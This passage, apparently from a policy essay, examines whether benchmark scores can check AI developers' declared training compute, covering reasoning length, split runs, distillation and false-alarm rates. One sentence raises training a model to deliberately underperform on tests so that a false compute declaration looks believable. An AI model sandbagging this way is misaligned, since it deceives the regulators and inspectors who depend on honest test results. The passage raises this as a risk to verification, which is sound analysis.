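Outsiders can test only the models they can use. A company that trains a large model for its own staff, or only to produce smaller models from it, need not let anyone else run it. An inspector would then need access to the model, which removes this method's main advantage over a site visit.

A released model can score higher on a test without extra training if it reasons for longer. On the index that MIRI used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with reasoning switched on and 41 with it switched off. An inspector who used both scores would get two different estimates of the model's training compute. Testing every model with the same limit on answer length would make the comparison fairer, though older models may not be able to use long reasoning at all.

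Access to tools has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that a model's practical abilities depend heavily on whether it can search the web or run code. Developers can also raise scores by tuning a model to popular benchmarks, and some benchmark questions end up in training data. All of these can make an honest declaration of training compute look too low. A developer could make a false declaration more believable by training its model to deliberately underperform in tests.

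### What an anomaly could justify

Test scores have a clear advantage over power readings and chip counts on only one of the five tests drawn from the CFC-11 case, tracing a signal to its source. Each score belongs to a particular model, wherever the developer trained it. If a developer splits training into two runs, continues the second from the first, and declares only the second, the finished model still benefits from both. Splitting the training does not change a site's electricity use, but it could make the model look too capable for its declared compute.

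The difference would be hard to detect, though, because doubling the compute raises capability by only about 0.12 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Distillation could also produce the same difference even if the declared compute were correct.

Scores meet the other tests less well. Outsiders can examine a model without special permission only if the company has released it. More compute also doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly outperforming rivals' best models. Estimates of FLOP based on scores can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a high score can come from better data, new training methods or longer reasoning rather than unreported training compute.

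To limit false accusations, a regulator could question only declarations that are too low to be explained by any plausible rate of progress. At 200-fold a year, the top of the MIRI author's range, a developer could match a year-old model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using 0.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a false declaration of 0.75 × 10²⁵ would pass easily. The rule would still have flagged DeepSeek-V3. Five months of progress at that rate reduces Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 0.42 × 10²⁵, and DeepSeek's figures imply 0.33 × 10²⁵.

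Ho and colleagues tested a related use of their scale, a detector for sudden accelerations in AI progress. On simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of cases on average. They recommend using it alongside other evidence to select cases for further investigation. A detector for under-reporting might perform better or worse. If it had the same false-alarm rate, and 5 out of 100 declarations were false, it would flag about 36 of the 95 accurate declarations and at most 5 false ones.

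That would be far too unreliable to justify a fine, but it could be acceptable for deciding whose records to request first. Inspectors could ask the developer what parameters the run started from, how many tokens it used and which chips it ran on, then compare the answers with logs and invoices.

A regulator might not need to establish how much compute was used before acting. The European Commission can consider test results when it designates a model that falls below the threshold, so it could apply the stricter rules based on what the model can do, even if the declared compute is accurate.
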